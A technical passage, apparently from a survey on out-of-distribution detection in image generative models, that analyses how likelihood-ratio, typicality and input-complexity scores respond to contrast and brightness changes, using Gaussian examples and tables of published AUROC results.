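Likelihood ratios do have an exact invariance, but it concerns a different operation from a contrast change. Le Lan and Dinh consider an invertible function $f$ that re-expresses every image in new coordinates. The density of the re-expressed data is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

The determinant is called the Jacobian of $f$. The reference density changes by the same factor, so the factor cancels:

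$$\frac{p_{f(X)}(f(x))}{r_{f(X)}(f(x))} = \frac{p_X(x)}{r_X(x)}.$$

Plain likelihood lacks this property. If $f$ is linear, the Jacobian is the same for all images, so their likelihood ranking does not change. A camera's brightness curve, which stretches dark values more than bright ones, has a different Jacobian for each image and can change the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a continuous distribution with positive density everywhere, an invertible change of variables can give the points almost any ranking. The results of thresholding likelihood therefore depend on the file format even when the density model is perfect, while an ideal ratio is unaffected by the format.

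One number is enough to see how this differs from rescaling an input. Let $p$ be $N(0,1)$ and $r$ be $N(0,2)$, where the second parameter is the variance. An input of 2 has the score

$$\log p(2) - \log r(2) = \tfrac12\log 2 - \tfrac{4}{2} + \tfrac{4}{4} = -0.653.$$

Suppose the units become half as large. The input becomes 4, the target model becomes $N(0,4)$ and the reference becomes $N(0,8)$. The score is $\tfrac12\log 2 - \tfrac{16}{8} + \tfrac{16}{16}$, which is again −0.653. Now suppose the input doubles to 4 while the models remain $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,2)$. The score falls to −3.653. This calculation has no Jacobian because the input has moved to a different point in the same coordinates.

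In every contrast experiment, the experimenter trains both models on ordinary images, keeps them fixed and changes the test images. The invariance that Le Lan and Dinh describe therefore does not protect against a change of contrast.

Even a true change of units leaves the likelihood ratio exactly unchanged only if both densities are transformed exactly. Two networks retrained on the re-expressed data are new approximations, and their errors may differ from the old ones. A compressor cannot be adjusted for a change of units at all. For example, if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, a correctly transformed density would assign each image the same value as before, but PNG would compress the shuffled photographs much worse because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar.

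### A Gaussian illustration

The same pair of Gaussians shows how contrast moves a ratio in many dimensions. This is an illustration and not a model of photographs. Let an image have $D$ independent pixel values with zero as the average grey, and let its own mean be zero too, so that a contrast factor $a$ just multiplies every value by $a$. Let $s$ be the mean of the squared values. The target model gives each value variance 1, the reference gives it variance $v$, and the score per dimension is

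$$\frac{\log p(x) - \log r(x)}{D} = \tfrac12\log v - \frac{s}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{v}\right).$$

With $v = 2$ this is $0.347 - 0.25s$, and with $v = 0.5$ it is $-0.347 + 0.5s$. An average ID image has $s = 1$.

| Mean squared value s | log p per dimension | Score with v = 2 | Score with v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat grey) | −0.919 | 0.347 | −0.347 |
| 0.25 | −1.044 | 0.284 | −0.222 |
| 1 (average ID image) | −1.419 | 0.097 | 0.153 |
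| 4 | −2.919 | −0.653 | 1.653 |

An OOD image with $s = 4$ scores −0.653 under the broader reference ($v = 2$), well below the average ID image, so the detector flags it. Halving the image's contrast divides $s$ by four and raises the score to 0.097, the same as an average ID image, although the picture still shows the same thing. Reducing the contrast further raises the score above that of ordinary ID images, and a flat grey image gets the highest score of all.

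With the narrower reference ($v = 0.5$), the direction reverses. The image with $s = 4$ scores higher than familiar images, so the detector accepts it, and the flat image scores lowest.

In this example the reference adds no information about the individual image. Both log-densities depend on $x$ only through $s$, so one can write the score in terms of the likelihood:

$$\frac{\log p(x) - \log r(x)}{D} = \left(1 - \frac1v\right)\frac{\log p(x)}{D} + \text{constant}.$$

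The ratio ranks all images exactly as the likelihood does if $v$ is above 1, and in reverse order if $v$ is below 1. When each input is a single number and the foreign data come from $N(0, 0.01)$, the likelihood has an AUROC of about 0.06. The ratio to any broader Gaussian has the same AUROC, and the ratio to any narrower one has an AUROC of 0.94. For foreign data from $N(0,4)$, the two ratios have AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.30. So no single zero-mean Gaussian reference detects both kinds of foreign data, even though the ratio cancels the entropy.

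A typicality test would do better here. Serrà and colleagues tested this kind of two-sided score on single images, using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. It reached an AUROC of 0.845 on SVHN and 0.963 on constant images, but only 0.458 on CelebA, whose likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10.

The broader reference also fails the condition of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. The reference $N(0,2)$ fits foreign data from $N(0, 0.01)$ much worse than it fits the ID data, with divergences of 2.15 and 0.097 nats respectively. The condition therefore doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, and the ratio does rank the foreign data as more familiar than the ID data.

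Contrast has a large effect on the score because images have many dimensions. With 3,072 independent values and $v = 2$, the total score of ID images has a standard deviation of about 20 nats. Reducing the contrast of an average ID image by only 5% raises its score by 75 nats, or almost four standard deviations. This calculation overstates the effect for photographs, because their pixels are correlated and their contrast varies widely between images, so their ID scores are much more spread out.

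More importantly, the illustration does not explain how well a real detector performs. A background model trained on randomly damaged copies has to allow for larger differences between neighbouring pixels, so it resembles the broader reference. If images were Gaussian, the ratio would then probably rank smooth house numbers about as badly as the likelihood does. Ren and colleagues instead measured an AUROC of 0.931, so their ratio must pick up patterns that a variance cannot describe.

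### Directions in which the models agree

The single variance $v$ makes the two models differ everywhere. Ren and colleagues argue that the background cancels because both models fit it equally well. A slightly larger Gaussian example can include a background that both models share.

Suppose an image has eleven independent components, each a combination of pixel values, such as the difference between the left and right halves. Both models assign variance 1 to ten of them. The target model also assigns variance 1 to the eleventh, but the reference model assigns it variance 2. Whatever their values, the first ten components add the same amount to $\log p(x)$ and $\log r(x)$, so the score depends only on the eleventh.

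| Input | Mean square in the shared components | Square in the eleventh | log p | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 1 | −15.61 | 0.097 |
| Foreign | 0.1 | 4 | −12.61 | −0.653 |
| Foreign, shared components halved | 0.025 | 4 | −12.23 | −0.653 |
| Foreign, everything halved | 0.025 | 1 | −10.73 | 0.097 |

The foreign input is smoother than the familiar one in the ten shared components and more extreme in the eleventh. Its smoothness gives it the higher likelihood, so a threshold on likelihood alone accepts it. The shared components cancel in the ratio, which correctly ranks the foreign input as the less familiar of the two. The method is meant to make this correction, which is possible here only because the example has more than one direction.

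Halving the shared components raises the likelihood further but does not affect the ratio. A real contrast change, however, multiplies every deviation from the mean by the same factor, including the one on which the two models disagree. After this change, the foreign input has the same ratio as the familiar one.

The ratio can therefore remove most of the effect of variance on the ranking of two datasets and still change a lot when an image is rescaled. Good results on unaltered SVHN images mainly show that the models assign similar likelihoods to what the datasets have in common, and show little about how the remaining difference between the models depends on scale.

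### Rounding and compressed length

The input-complexity score uses a compressor as its reference, and reducing an image's contrast shortens its compressed length because pixel values are rounded. If all deviations were halved and stored exactly, doubling them would recover the original. Storing the results in an 8-bit file rounds them to whole numbers, so some different values become the same and information is lost.

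Reducing an image's contrast makes it compress to a smaller size for two reasons. Fewer levels occur, so each value takes fewer bits to specify, and neighbouring pixels are equal more often. PNG predicts each value from its neighbours and then encodes repeated sequences compactly, so long runs of equal values add very little to the file size. Serrà and colleagues require all images to have the same bit depth before comparing their compressed lengths. A reduced-contrast image formally meets this requirement, since its file still has 8 bits per value, but it uses fewer of the available levels.

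The size of the effect is easy to calculate for an idealised image whose pixels independently follow a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 8 levels. The calculation assumes that the compressor adapts perfectly to each image's contrast and that the target model is a Gaussian fitted to images at the original contrast. The table gives the results in bits per pixel.

| Contrast factor a | Pixels that round to the mean | Compressor | Target model | Complexity score |
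|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 6.05 | 7.21 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 5% | 5.05 | 5.05 | 0.00 |
| 1/2 | 10% | 4.05 | 4.51 | 0.46 |
| 1/4 | 20% | 3.06 | 4.37 | 1.31 |
| 1/8 | 38% | 2.10 | 4.34 | 2.23 |
| 1/16 | 68% | 1.24 | 4.33 | 3.09 |
| 1/32 | 95% | 0.31 | 4.33 | 4.01 |

Each halving of contrast shortens the compressed image by about one bit per pixel until most pixels are equal, after which its length approaches zero. The target model's code length also falls with contrast, but never below 4.33 bits per pixel, because its Gaussian has a fixed width and peak. The complexity score is the difference between the two lengths, so it grows.

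Reducing contrast thus makes these images look more anomalous, whereas with the broader Gaussian reference it makes them look less so. Raising contrast also makes them look more anomalous. The divergence formula explains why the score is lowest at $a = 1$. A compressor that adapts to each image fits every test distribution almost perfectly, so $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)$ is close to zero. The average complexity score, which has the opposite sign to the ratio, is then about $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. This divergence is smallest when the test images match the target model.

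Serrà and colleagues make a similar argument in words. They expect simple foreign images to score high because a compressor encodes them in very few bits. They expect complex ones to score high because a general compressor still predicts them better than a specialised model does. Their score perfectly separated both random noise and constant images from CIFAR-10, although plain likelihood already detected the noise.

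The score still depends on contrast. Under the idealised model, an OOD image with half the usual contrast scores 0.46, and doubling its contrast brings the score to zero. PNG, however, is far from a perfect code, and a network like PixelCNN++ can infer from the first pixels that an image is faint and adjust its later predictions, which narrows the gap. Serrà and colleagues did not vary the contrast of photographs, so their results do not show how large the effect is in practice.

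### The most powerful detector for a known alternative

All these scores depend on the choice of $r$. A classical result identifies the best choice when the distribution of the OOD inputs, $p_{\text{out}}$, is known. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 compares detectors that flag the same share of ID inputs. Among them, the one that flags every input for which

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p(x)} > \tau$$

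catches the largest share of OOD inputs, where $p$ is the true ID density and $\tau$ sets the false-positive rate.

Flagging a small region around $x$ adds false positives in proportion to $p(x)$ and correct detections in proportion to $p_{\text{out}}(x)$. To get the most detections for a fixed false-positive rate, one flags the regions with the highest ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p(x)$ first and stops when that rate is reached.

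Paplhám and colleagues point out that the result holds whether the OOD inputs are new classes, corrupted images or images from another domain. Since the ratio is best at every false-positive rate, it also has the highest possible AUROC. If one kind of error matters more than the other, the optimal score is the same and only the cutoff changes.

Zhang and Wischik add a Bayesian version. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, and $L$ is the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p(x)$, the probability that $x$ is OOD is

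$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi L}}.$$

If 1% of inputs are OOD, an input with a likelihood ratio $L$ of 20 has about a 17% probability of being OOD. This probability always rises with $L$, so ranking inputs by either gives the same order.

The lemma also implies that a wrong density model can detect OOD data better than the true one when the distributions overlap. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider a model whose density is proportional to $p(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$. Thresholding its likelihood is the optimal test, even though the model misrepresents the ID data. They conclude that comparing two likelihood ratios is useful only if everyone agrees on which OOD distributions matter.

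### The reference as a stand-in for the OOD data

In practice nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$. Zhang and Wischik argue that every reference model is a guess at it, which they call an OOD proxy. Background models, compressors and broad image models are all proxies in this sense, and so is the constant density implicit in a plain likelihood threshold. Another proxy is a model trained on the ID images but limited to a small neighbourhood of each pixel, so that it learns local texture but not objects.

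Zhang and Wischik also express some classifier-based detectors as likelihood ratios. One common detector flags an image when the classifier's predicted class probabilities have high entropy. This is equivalent to using a ratio in which the proxy is the ID density multiplied by the exponential of that entropy. Zhang and Wischik know of no work on what images from such a proxy would look like, so it is hard to judge whether the proxy is a reasonable guess.

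On this view, likelihood ratios are the principled way to detect OOD inputs, and thresholding the likelihood is a special case that uses a poor proxy for the out-of-distribution density. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still takes this view, treating the detection of unfamiliar pixels as the same test between two hypotheses. It gets the alternative from outlier exposure, which means training on examples of other data. Instead of fitting two densities, it estimates their ratio directly with a classifier that separates the two groups of features.

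In the Gaussian example, a reference with variance 2, used as a proxy for the foreign data, gives the optimal test when the foreign data also has variance 2. All zero-mean Gaussian references broader than the ID data produce the same ranking, so the test is also optimal against foreign data from any of them. Against foreign data from any narrower zero-mean Gaussian, it produces the exact reverse of the optimal ranking and therefore the lowest possible AUROC.

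Changing the reference can change how the score responds to scale, even when the target model and the score's formula stay the same. Suppose a user expects out-of-distribution values to be either much closer to zero than usual or much further away, and so uses an equal mixture of $N(0, 0.25)$ and $N(0, 4)$ as the reference. The ratio score is then −0.22 at $x = 0$, 0.53 at $x = 1$ and −1.99 at $x = 3$, so it flags values near zero and far from zero but accepts those in between.

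Zhang and Wischik leave open whether a proxy will work against out-of-distribution data that it doesn't resemble. They suspect that real images from a broad collection work better as proxies than altered in-distribution images because the collection is closer to the usual test sets or overlaps with them. If so, part of their success comes from a chance match between the proxy and the benchmark.

### Is sensitivity to scale a defect?

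Sensitivity to contrast is useful when out-of-distribution inputs have unusual contrast. SVHN images have less contrast than CIFAR-10 images, so contrast is evidence about which dataset an image comes from. The Neyman–Pearson test uses all such evidence, and a detector that ignored contrast would usually have a lower AUROC on the unaltered images.

Rescaling the house numbers changes the alternative distribution. A reference chosen to represent ordinary house numbers may not represent low- or high-contrast ones, and the lemma's guarantee does not hold when the alternative is wrong. In that sense, a drop in AUROC is a predictable result of the choice of reference.

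Zhang and Wischik go further and propose defining the semantics of the ID data as whatever features the proxy lacks. If the proxy has a different distribution of contrast, contrast is semantic by definition, and the score should respond to it. This definition is consistent, but it doesn't determine which features matter to a user. Someone who wants to know whether a photograph shows a known kind of animal does not care whether it was taken in fog, so a proxy that differs from the target model in contrast is wrong for that user.

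The designers of the detectors mostly had that user in mind. Ren and colleagues wanted the score to depend only on patterns specific to the ID data, and Serrà and colleagues wanted a reference with no bias towards particular content. Given those aims, it is a shortcoming that the score changes when only the contrast does, even if the change follows mathematically from the two models.

Nor is the shortcoming built into ratios as such. Write $c$ for the contrast of an image and $u$ for everything else about it: its mean, and its pattern after scaling to a standard contrast. The log-ratio then splits into two parts:

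$$\log\frac{p(x)}{r(x)} = \log\frac{p(u)}{r(u)} + \log\frac{p(c \mid u)}{r(c \mid u)}.$$

If both models assign the same distribution of contrast to each pattern, the last term is zero, and changing the contrast does not change the score as long as clipping and rounding leave the pattern intact. A background model trained on images with randomly replaced pixels does not meet this condition. A replacement value drawn from 0 to 255 barely stands out in a high-contrast photograph but stands out clearly in a low-contrast one, so the background model learns a relation between contrast and pattern that the target model does not share.

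## Measured detection under changed contrast and brightness

Theory does not predict how much detection suffers when contrast or brightness changes, but two studies have measured it. Zhang and colleagues (2020) changed the contrast of out-of-distribution images and evaluated the typicality test and the input-complexity score on them. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) changed the brightness of such images and evaluated the likelihood ratio to a background model. Both studies left the in-distribution images unchanged.

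### Contrast factors that align the likelihoods

Zhang and colleagues chose a contrast factor $a$ for each pair of datasets so that the histogram of $\log p(x)$ for the foreign images matched the one for the ID images. Foreign images that are simpler than the training data usually need more contrast, and more complex ones need less. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, they doubled the contrast of the SVHN images. For a Glow trained on SVHN, they cut the contrast of the CIFAR-10 images by 88% ($a = 0.12$), which leaves at most about 31 of the 256 levels.

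Finding such a factor requires a whole dataset, since the aim is to match two histograms and not to disguise one particular image.

The operation may change brightness as well as contrast. Changing contrast about an image's own mean leaves a single-colour image unchanged, yet Zhang and colleagues list the Constant images and a version at contrast 0.1 as separate datasets. They also tested whether the codes that the SVHN-trained Glow gives these images follow a Gaussian distribution, and got a p-value of about $10^{-9}$ for the original images and 0.54 for the altered ones. This large difference suggests that the operation pulls pixels towards a fixed level, which would change brightness too.

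They also altered images by changing their latent codes rather than editing the pixels directly. They encoded an out-of-distribution image with Glow, rescaled its 768-number code to length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, where nearly all samples from the Gaussian prior lie, and decoded the result. The decoded images still looked like the original digits or letters, but a detector that uses only the code's distance from the centre would accept them.

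### The typicality test on aligned images

The typicality test can barely distinguish out-of-distribution images from in-distribution ones once their likelihoods coincide. The table gives AUROCs for groups of five images under Glow.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Contrast factor a | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 1.000 | 0.316 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.08 | 1.000 | 0.507 |
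| SVHN | ImageNet32 | 0.07 | 1.000 | 0.484 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.0 | 0.986 | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.284 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.115 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10 | 0.976 | 0.882 |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 0.005 | 0.775 | 0.250 |

The exception is MNIST, where the test still worked at ten times the contrast. Handwritten digits are already mostly black and white, so clipping probably prevents a higher contrast factor from changing them much.

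Many of the AUROC values are well below 0.5, so the altered foreign groups looked more typical than real ID groups. A narrower spread of likelihoods could cause this. If both kinds of image have normally distributed log-likelihoods centred on the training average, the AUROC is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(\sigma_{\text{OOD}}/\sigma_{\text{ID}})$, where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Foreign images with two thirds of the ID spread would give an AUROC of 0.374.

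However, a difference in spread alone does not explain the results for larger groups. Averaging over a group shrinks both standard deviations by the same factor, so the AUROC would not depend on group size if only the spreads differed. For CIFAR-10 at contrast 0.12, it fell from 0.375 with groups of two to 0.316 with groups of five and 0.250 with groups of ten. The held-out SVHN images are therefore probably a little off the training average, and further off than the greyed photographs are. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar mismatch for CelebA, where their typicality test had an AUROC of only 0.072 against unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. So some of the poor results come from imperfectly fitted models rather than from contrast.

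Much milder changes were enough to degrade detection with VAEs. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and groups of 25 images, multiplying the contrast of ImageNet32 by 0.8 lowered the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.478. Multiplying the contrast of SVHN by 1.5 lowered it from 0.998 to 0.600. A factor of 0.8 is far closer to everyday variation between photographs than a factor of 0.12.

The contrast factor needed to align two datasets also depends on the model. To align MNIST with FashionMNIST, Zhang and colleagues multiplied MNIST's contrast by 10 under Glow but by 0.4 under the VAE. A factor that makes a dataset harder to detect with one model may have no effect with another, or may make the dataset easier to detect.

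### The input-complexity score on aligned images

Zhang and colleagues then computed the input-complexity score for single images, using FLIF as the compressor. All of their results on altered images come from the Glow model trained on SVHN.

| Foreign images | Contrast factor a | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.438 | 0.753 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.12 | 0.449 | 0.752 |
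| CelebA | 0.08 | 0.831 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet32 | 0.07 | 0.787 | 0.996 |

Contrast clearly affects the score, but detection improved on three of the datasets and hardly changed on CelebA.

The way Zhang and colleagues chose the factors explains much of this. The gap between the average foreign score and the average ID score is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[-\log_2 p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[-\log_2 p(x)]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[\ell(x)]\big),$$

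where $\ell(x)$ is the compressed length. Aligning the likelihoods makes the first bracket roughly zero, so only the difference in compressed length remains. Zhang and colleagues found that lower contrast shortens FLIF files, and they class all four altered datasets as simpler than SVHN. The second bracket is then positive, and the altered images score as more anomalous on average than house numbers. For the original CIFAR-10 photographs, the first bracket is positive and the second negative. The two apparently almost cancel, which would explain an AUROC near chance.

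So the score flags greyed photographs because they compress unusually well for their likelihood. It would do so regardless of what they showed, and might flag greyed house numbers too.

Zhang and colleagues did not test increases in contrast, such as SVHN at twice its contrast under the CIFAR-10 Glow, which the typicality test failed to detect. With aligned likelihoods, the complexity score would detect these images only if they still compressed better than CIFAR-10 photographs. They might, because doubling the contrast adds at most about one bit per pixel value in the idealised calculation.

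Zhang and colleagues' version of the score also fell short of the results Serrà and colleagues published. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, they got 0.807 instead of 0.950 on SVHN, 0.621 instead of 0.863 on CelebA, and 0.509 instead of 0.736 on CIFAR-100. Serrà and colleagues had changed Glow's padding and removed one type of layer, while Zhang and colleagues used the standard version and could not explain the shortfall. Part of the gap may be because the earlier study used training images as its ID data.

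The starting value for CIFAR-10 is also uncertain, since Schirrmeister and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.744 instead of 0.438 on the same pair of datasets with PNG. From there, 0.753 on the altered images would be an improvement of only 0.009. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size because it follows from the shorter files.

Comparing 0.753 with 0.316 does not fairly rank the two detectors, because the typicality test evaluated groups of five images and the complexity score evaluated single images, which is usually harder. The typicality test also failed with groups of two, where its AUROC against CIFAR-10 fell from 0.999 to 0.375.

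Zhang and colleagues did not test the background-model ratio of Ren and colleagues. They explained that Serrà and colleagues had interpreted their own score as a likelihood ratio and reported better results with it, and that Ren and colleagues had published no results for flows. Zhang and colleagues' remark that changes of contrast can affect likelihood ratios therefore rests on the complexity score alone. That evidence does not apply to a background model, because a compressor adapts to the contrast of each image, whereas a background model is fitted to one training set.

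*Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a later version of the work. In it, the typicality test averaged 0.646 on groups of five. On single images, the baseline averaged about 0.855, 5.2 points below the paper's own detector. The complexity score averaged 0.752 over 23 single-image tests in the 2020 version, so the later comparison used a stronger baseline, different tests or both. These averages cover many dataset pairs, so they cannot isolate the effect of contrast.

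### The ratio under changed brightness

The direct test of the ratio to a background model comes from Choi and colleagues, who trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and used CelebA faces as the out-of-distribution images, with brightness factors $b$ from 0.2 to 1.8. They chose brightness because the perturbations normally used to train a background model add noise or blur and leave an image's overall brightness roughly unchanged. A detector tuned to one kind of perturbation might therefore fail on another kind of variation.

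They compared four background models, each trained on CIFAR-10 images with a different perturbation:

- **Random noise** replaces 20% of the pixels with random values, as Ren and colleagues did.
- **Gaussian blur** averages each pixel with its immediate neighbours.
- **DCT blur** writes the image as a sum of cosine waves and keeps only strong ones.
- **SVD blur** writes each colour channel as a sum of 32 simple patterns and drops the 28 weakest.

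The table gives the ratio's AUROC on CelebA with each reference.

| Brightness factor b | Random noise | Gaussian blur | DCT blur | SVD blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.941 | 0.822 | 0.575 |
| 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.557 |
| 0.6 | 0.205 | 0.657 | 0.562 | 0.440 |
| 0.8 | 0.269 | 0.577 | 0.461 | 0.388 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.458 | 0.373 | 0.324 |
| 1.2 | 0.564 | 0.087 | 0.463 | 0.564 |
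| 1.4 | 0.721 | 0.019 | 0.459 | 0.630 |
| 1.6 | 0.811 | 0.007 | 0.416 | 0.593 |
| 1.8 | 0.870 | 0.004 | 0.371 | 0.524 |

With the random-noise reference, the darkest faces almost always score as more familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs, and the brightest ones usually score as less familiar. With the Gaussian-blur reference, the order is reversed. The target model's training data and the test images are the same in both columns, so whether darkening a face makes it harder or easier to detect depends only on the choice of perturbation.

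The other two references give less regular results. With DCT blur, the AUROC falls as the faces approach normal brightness and then stays between 0.37 and 0.46. With SVD blur, the AUROC varies least but reaches only 0.630 at best.

None of the four ratios detected faces at normal brightness, where all the AUROCs are below 0.5. The AUROC of 0.870 at the highest brightness therefore reflects a response to brightness rather than recognition of faces as out-of-distribution. The detector would probably respond to a brightened photograph of a dog as well.

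Several curves change sharply between $b = 1.0$ and $b = 1.2$. With Gaussian blur, for example, the AUROC drops by 0.371 there, compared with about 0.1 in each earlier step. Clipping also starts in this step. At $b = 1.2$ every value above 212 becomes 255, and at $b = 1.8$ every value above 141 does, which turns bright skin and backgrounds into flat white patches. Clipping is a plausible cause, but Choi and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of the rest of the brightness change.

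Brightness can also affect detectors that don't use likelihood ratios. Choi and colleagues tested random network distillation, which has no density model. It trains a network to match one fixed random network on ID images and another on perturbed copies, then flags inputs on which the trained network matches the first poorly. Its AUROC on CelebA was below 0.1 at brightness 0.4 and at least 0.893 at brightness 1.8 with all four perturbations, whereas the likelihood ratio's response to brightness changed direction depending on the perturbation.

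### House numbers and handwritten characters

The paper's appendix repeats the experiment with SVHN and with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, again using a target model trained on CIFAR-10. For Omniglot, the SVD blur dropped 22 patterns instead of 28.

| Foreign images | Reference | b = 0.2 | b = 0.6 | b = 1.0 | b = 1.4 | b = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
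| SVHN | Random noise | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.208 | 0.457 |
| SVHN | Gaussian blur | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.947 | 0.638 | 0.312 |
| SVHN | DCT blur | 0.653 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.927 | 0.886 |
| SVHN | SVD blur | 0.296 | 0.874 | 0.913 | 0.880 | 0.749 |
| Omniglot | Random noise | 0.010 | 0.338 | 0.961 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Omniglot | Gaussian blur | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Omniglot | DCT blur | 0.460 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.106 | 0.015 |
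| Omniglot | SVD blur | 0.046 | 0.192 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

The SVHN results are more informative than those for CelebA because three of the ratios work at normal brightness. Brightening the house numbers lowered the AUROC of the Gaussian-blur ratio from 0.947 to 0.312, and darkening them lowered that of the SVD-blur ratio from 0.913 to 0.296. In both cases, a detector that had ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly became worse than chance, although the digits were the same.

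The DCT-blur ratio held up much better on house numbers, staying between 0.886 and 0.963 from brightness 0.4 to 1.8 and falling much lower only at 0.2. So a ratio can be fairly stable under brightness changes on at least one dataset. But on Omniglot, the same kind of reference gave 0.033 at normal brightness, and only the random-noise reference worked. Choosing the reference that was most stable on house numbers would therefore have meant missing almost all the handwritten characters in Omniglot.

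The Omniglot values hardly change above normal brightness. These characters are essentially black and white, so multiplying their pixel values by more than one and clipping the result gives nearly the same image. Two published values for the random-noise reference do not fit the pattern: 0.008 at brightness 0.8 and 0.909 at 1.6. They are probably errors, but Choi and colleagues include them in the mean they report for the row.

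### Comparison with the Gaussian example

The reversal between random noise and Gaussian blur matches the two-Gaussian example, where the broader reference made high-contrast images look anomalous and the narrower one made low-contrast images look anomalous. The random-noise model resembles the broader reference. Blur reduces differences between neighbouring pixels, so a model trained on blurred images resembles the narrower one.

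In the example, the two AUROCs must also add up to one, because the two references rank all images in opposite orders. On SVHN, the measured AUROCs for random noise and Gaussian blur add up to between 0.997 and 1.019 at every brightness up to normal. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because one value is near zero and the other near one throughout that range. The sum falls to 0.77 for the brightest SVHN images and lies between 0.65 and 0.95 for CelebA. For Omniglot at brightness 0.2, it is only 0.13 because both ratios rank the dark characters as familiar, which no single scale could explain.

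The random-noise ratio passes 0.5, where the ranking reverses, between brightness 1.0 and 1.2 for CelebA, but has not reached it at 1.8 for SVHN. This difference makes sense because house numbers have less contrast than CIFAR-10 photographs, so they need more amplification before they look unusually varied.

Changing an image's brightness shifts its mean as well as its variance, and the Gaussian example does not include the shift in mean. Suppose a face has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, and two models are both centred on a grey level of 120. The average squared distance of the face's pixels from that level is 3,600 at normal brightness. At $b = 0.2$ the mean drops to 24 and the standard deviation to 12, so the average squared distance rises to $96^2 + 12^2 = 9{,}360$. At $b = 1.8$ it is $96^2 + 108^2 = 20{,}880$ before clipping.

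If the ratio depended on this total distance, the random-noise reference would make very dark and very bright faces both look anomalous, but in the experiment the darkest faces looked the most familiar. The measured curve therefore follows the differences within the image, which grow steadily with $b$, rather than the distance of its mean from the usual grey. One likely reason is that the target and background models assign fairly similar likelihoods to an image's overall brightness, which therefore cancels in the ratio, but different likelihoods to the differences between neighbouring pixels. Changing the contrast at a fixed mean would test this explanation, but Choi and colleagues varied only brightness.

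### Ratio and threshold on the same images

Neither study reports AUROCs for both a likelihood ratio and a plain likelihood threshold on the same rescaled images, but together they provide enough information for a partial comparison.

Whether the threshold or the complexity score detects better depends on the contrast. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the threshold's AUROC on aligned images should be close to 0.5, because they chose the factors to make it so. The complexity score reached 0.753 on the same greyed CIFAR-10 photographs. At full contrast, under a Glow trained on SVHN, the threshold detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.983 in the tests by Schirrmeister and colleagues, while the complexity score gave 0.438.

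The choice of factors also favours the complexity score. The score's AUROC is below 0.5 at full contrast and above 0.5 at a contrast of 0.12, so it presumably passes through 0.5 somewhere in between. At that contrast, which an adversary could choose, the score would do no better than chance, while the photographs' likelihoods would probably still be low enough for a threshold to catch many of them. Zhang and colleagues did not search for such a factor.

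Choi and colleagues report results for the plain likelihood only at normal brightness. With the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.428 on CelebA and 0.081 on SVHN, compared with 0.333 and 0.050 for the random-noise ratio. The two scores rank these images similarly, as they would with a broader Gaussian reference. If this similarity persisted at other brightness levels, a likelihood threshold would also miss dark images and flag bright ones, and the ratio would offer no protection. The scores differed on MNIST, however, where the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.000 and the ratio 0.825.

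The brightness results come only from VAEs, which suit the random-noise ratio badly. The ratio had reached 0.931 on SVHN with PixelCNN++, compared with 0.050 for the VAE. Choi and colleagues also tested it on Glow, where it reached 0.479 on SVHN, but they used only unaltered images. The good PixelCNN++ result might be more or less stable under rescaling, and the VAE results cannot show which, because the ratio already fails on the VAE before rescaling.

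Both studies also rescaled only out-of-distribution images, so their AUROCs do not measure how often a detector would reject a familiar object in a dark or hazy picture. If the ratio responds to CIFAR-10 photographs as it does to faces, the random-noise reference would produce more false alarms on bright pictures and the Gaussian-blur reference more on dark ones. A detector could then have a high AUROC on rescaled out-of-distribution images and still raise many false alarms in use.

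| Study | Target model | Change to the foreign images | How the factors were set | Detector tested on them | Plain likelihood on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, groups | Glow and VAE, several training sets | Contrast, 0.005 to 10 | To align likelihood histograms | Typicality test, groups of 2 to 50 | About 0.5 expected by design |
| Zhang and colleagues, single images | Glow trained on SVHN | Contrast, 0.07 to 0.12 | To align likelihood histograms | Input-complexity score with FLIF | About 0.5 expected by design |
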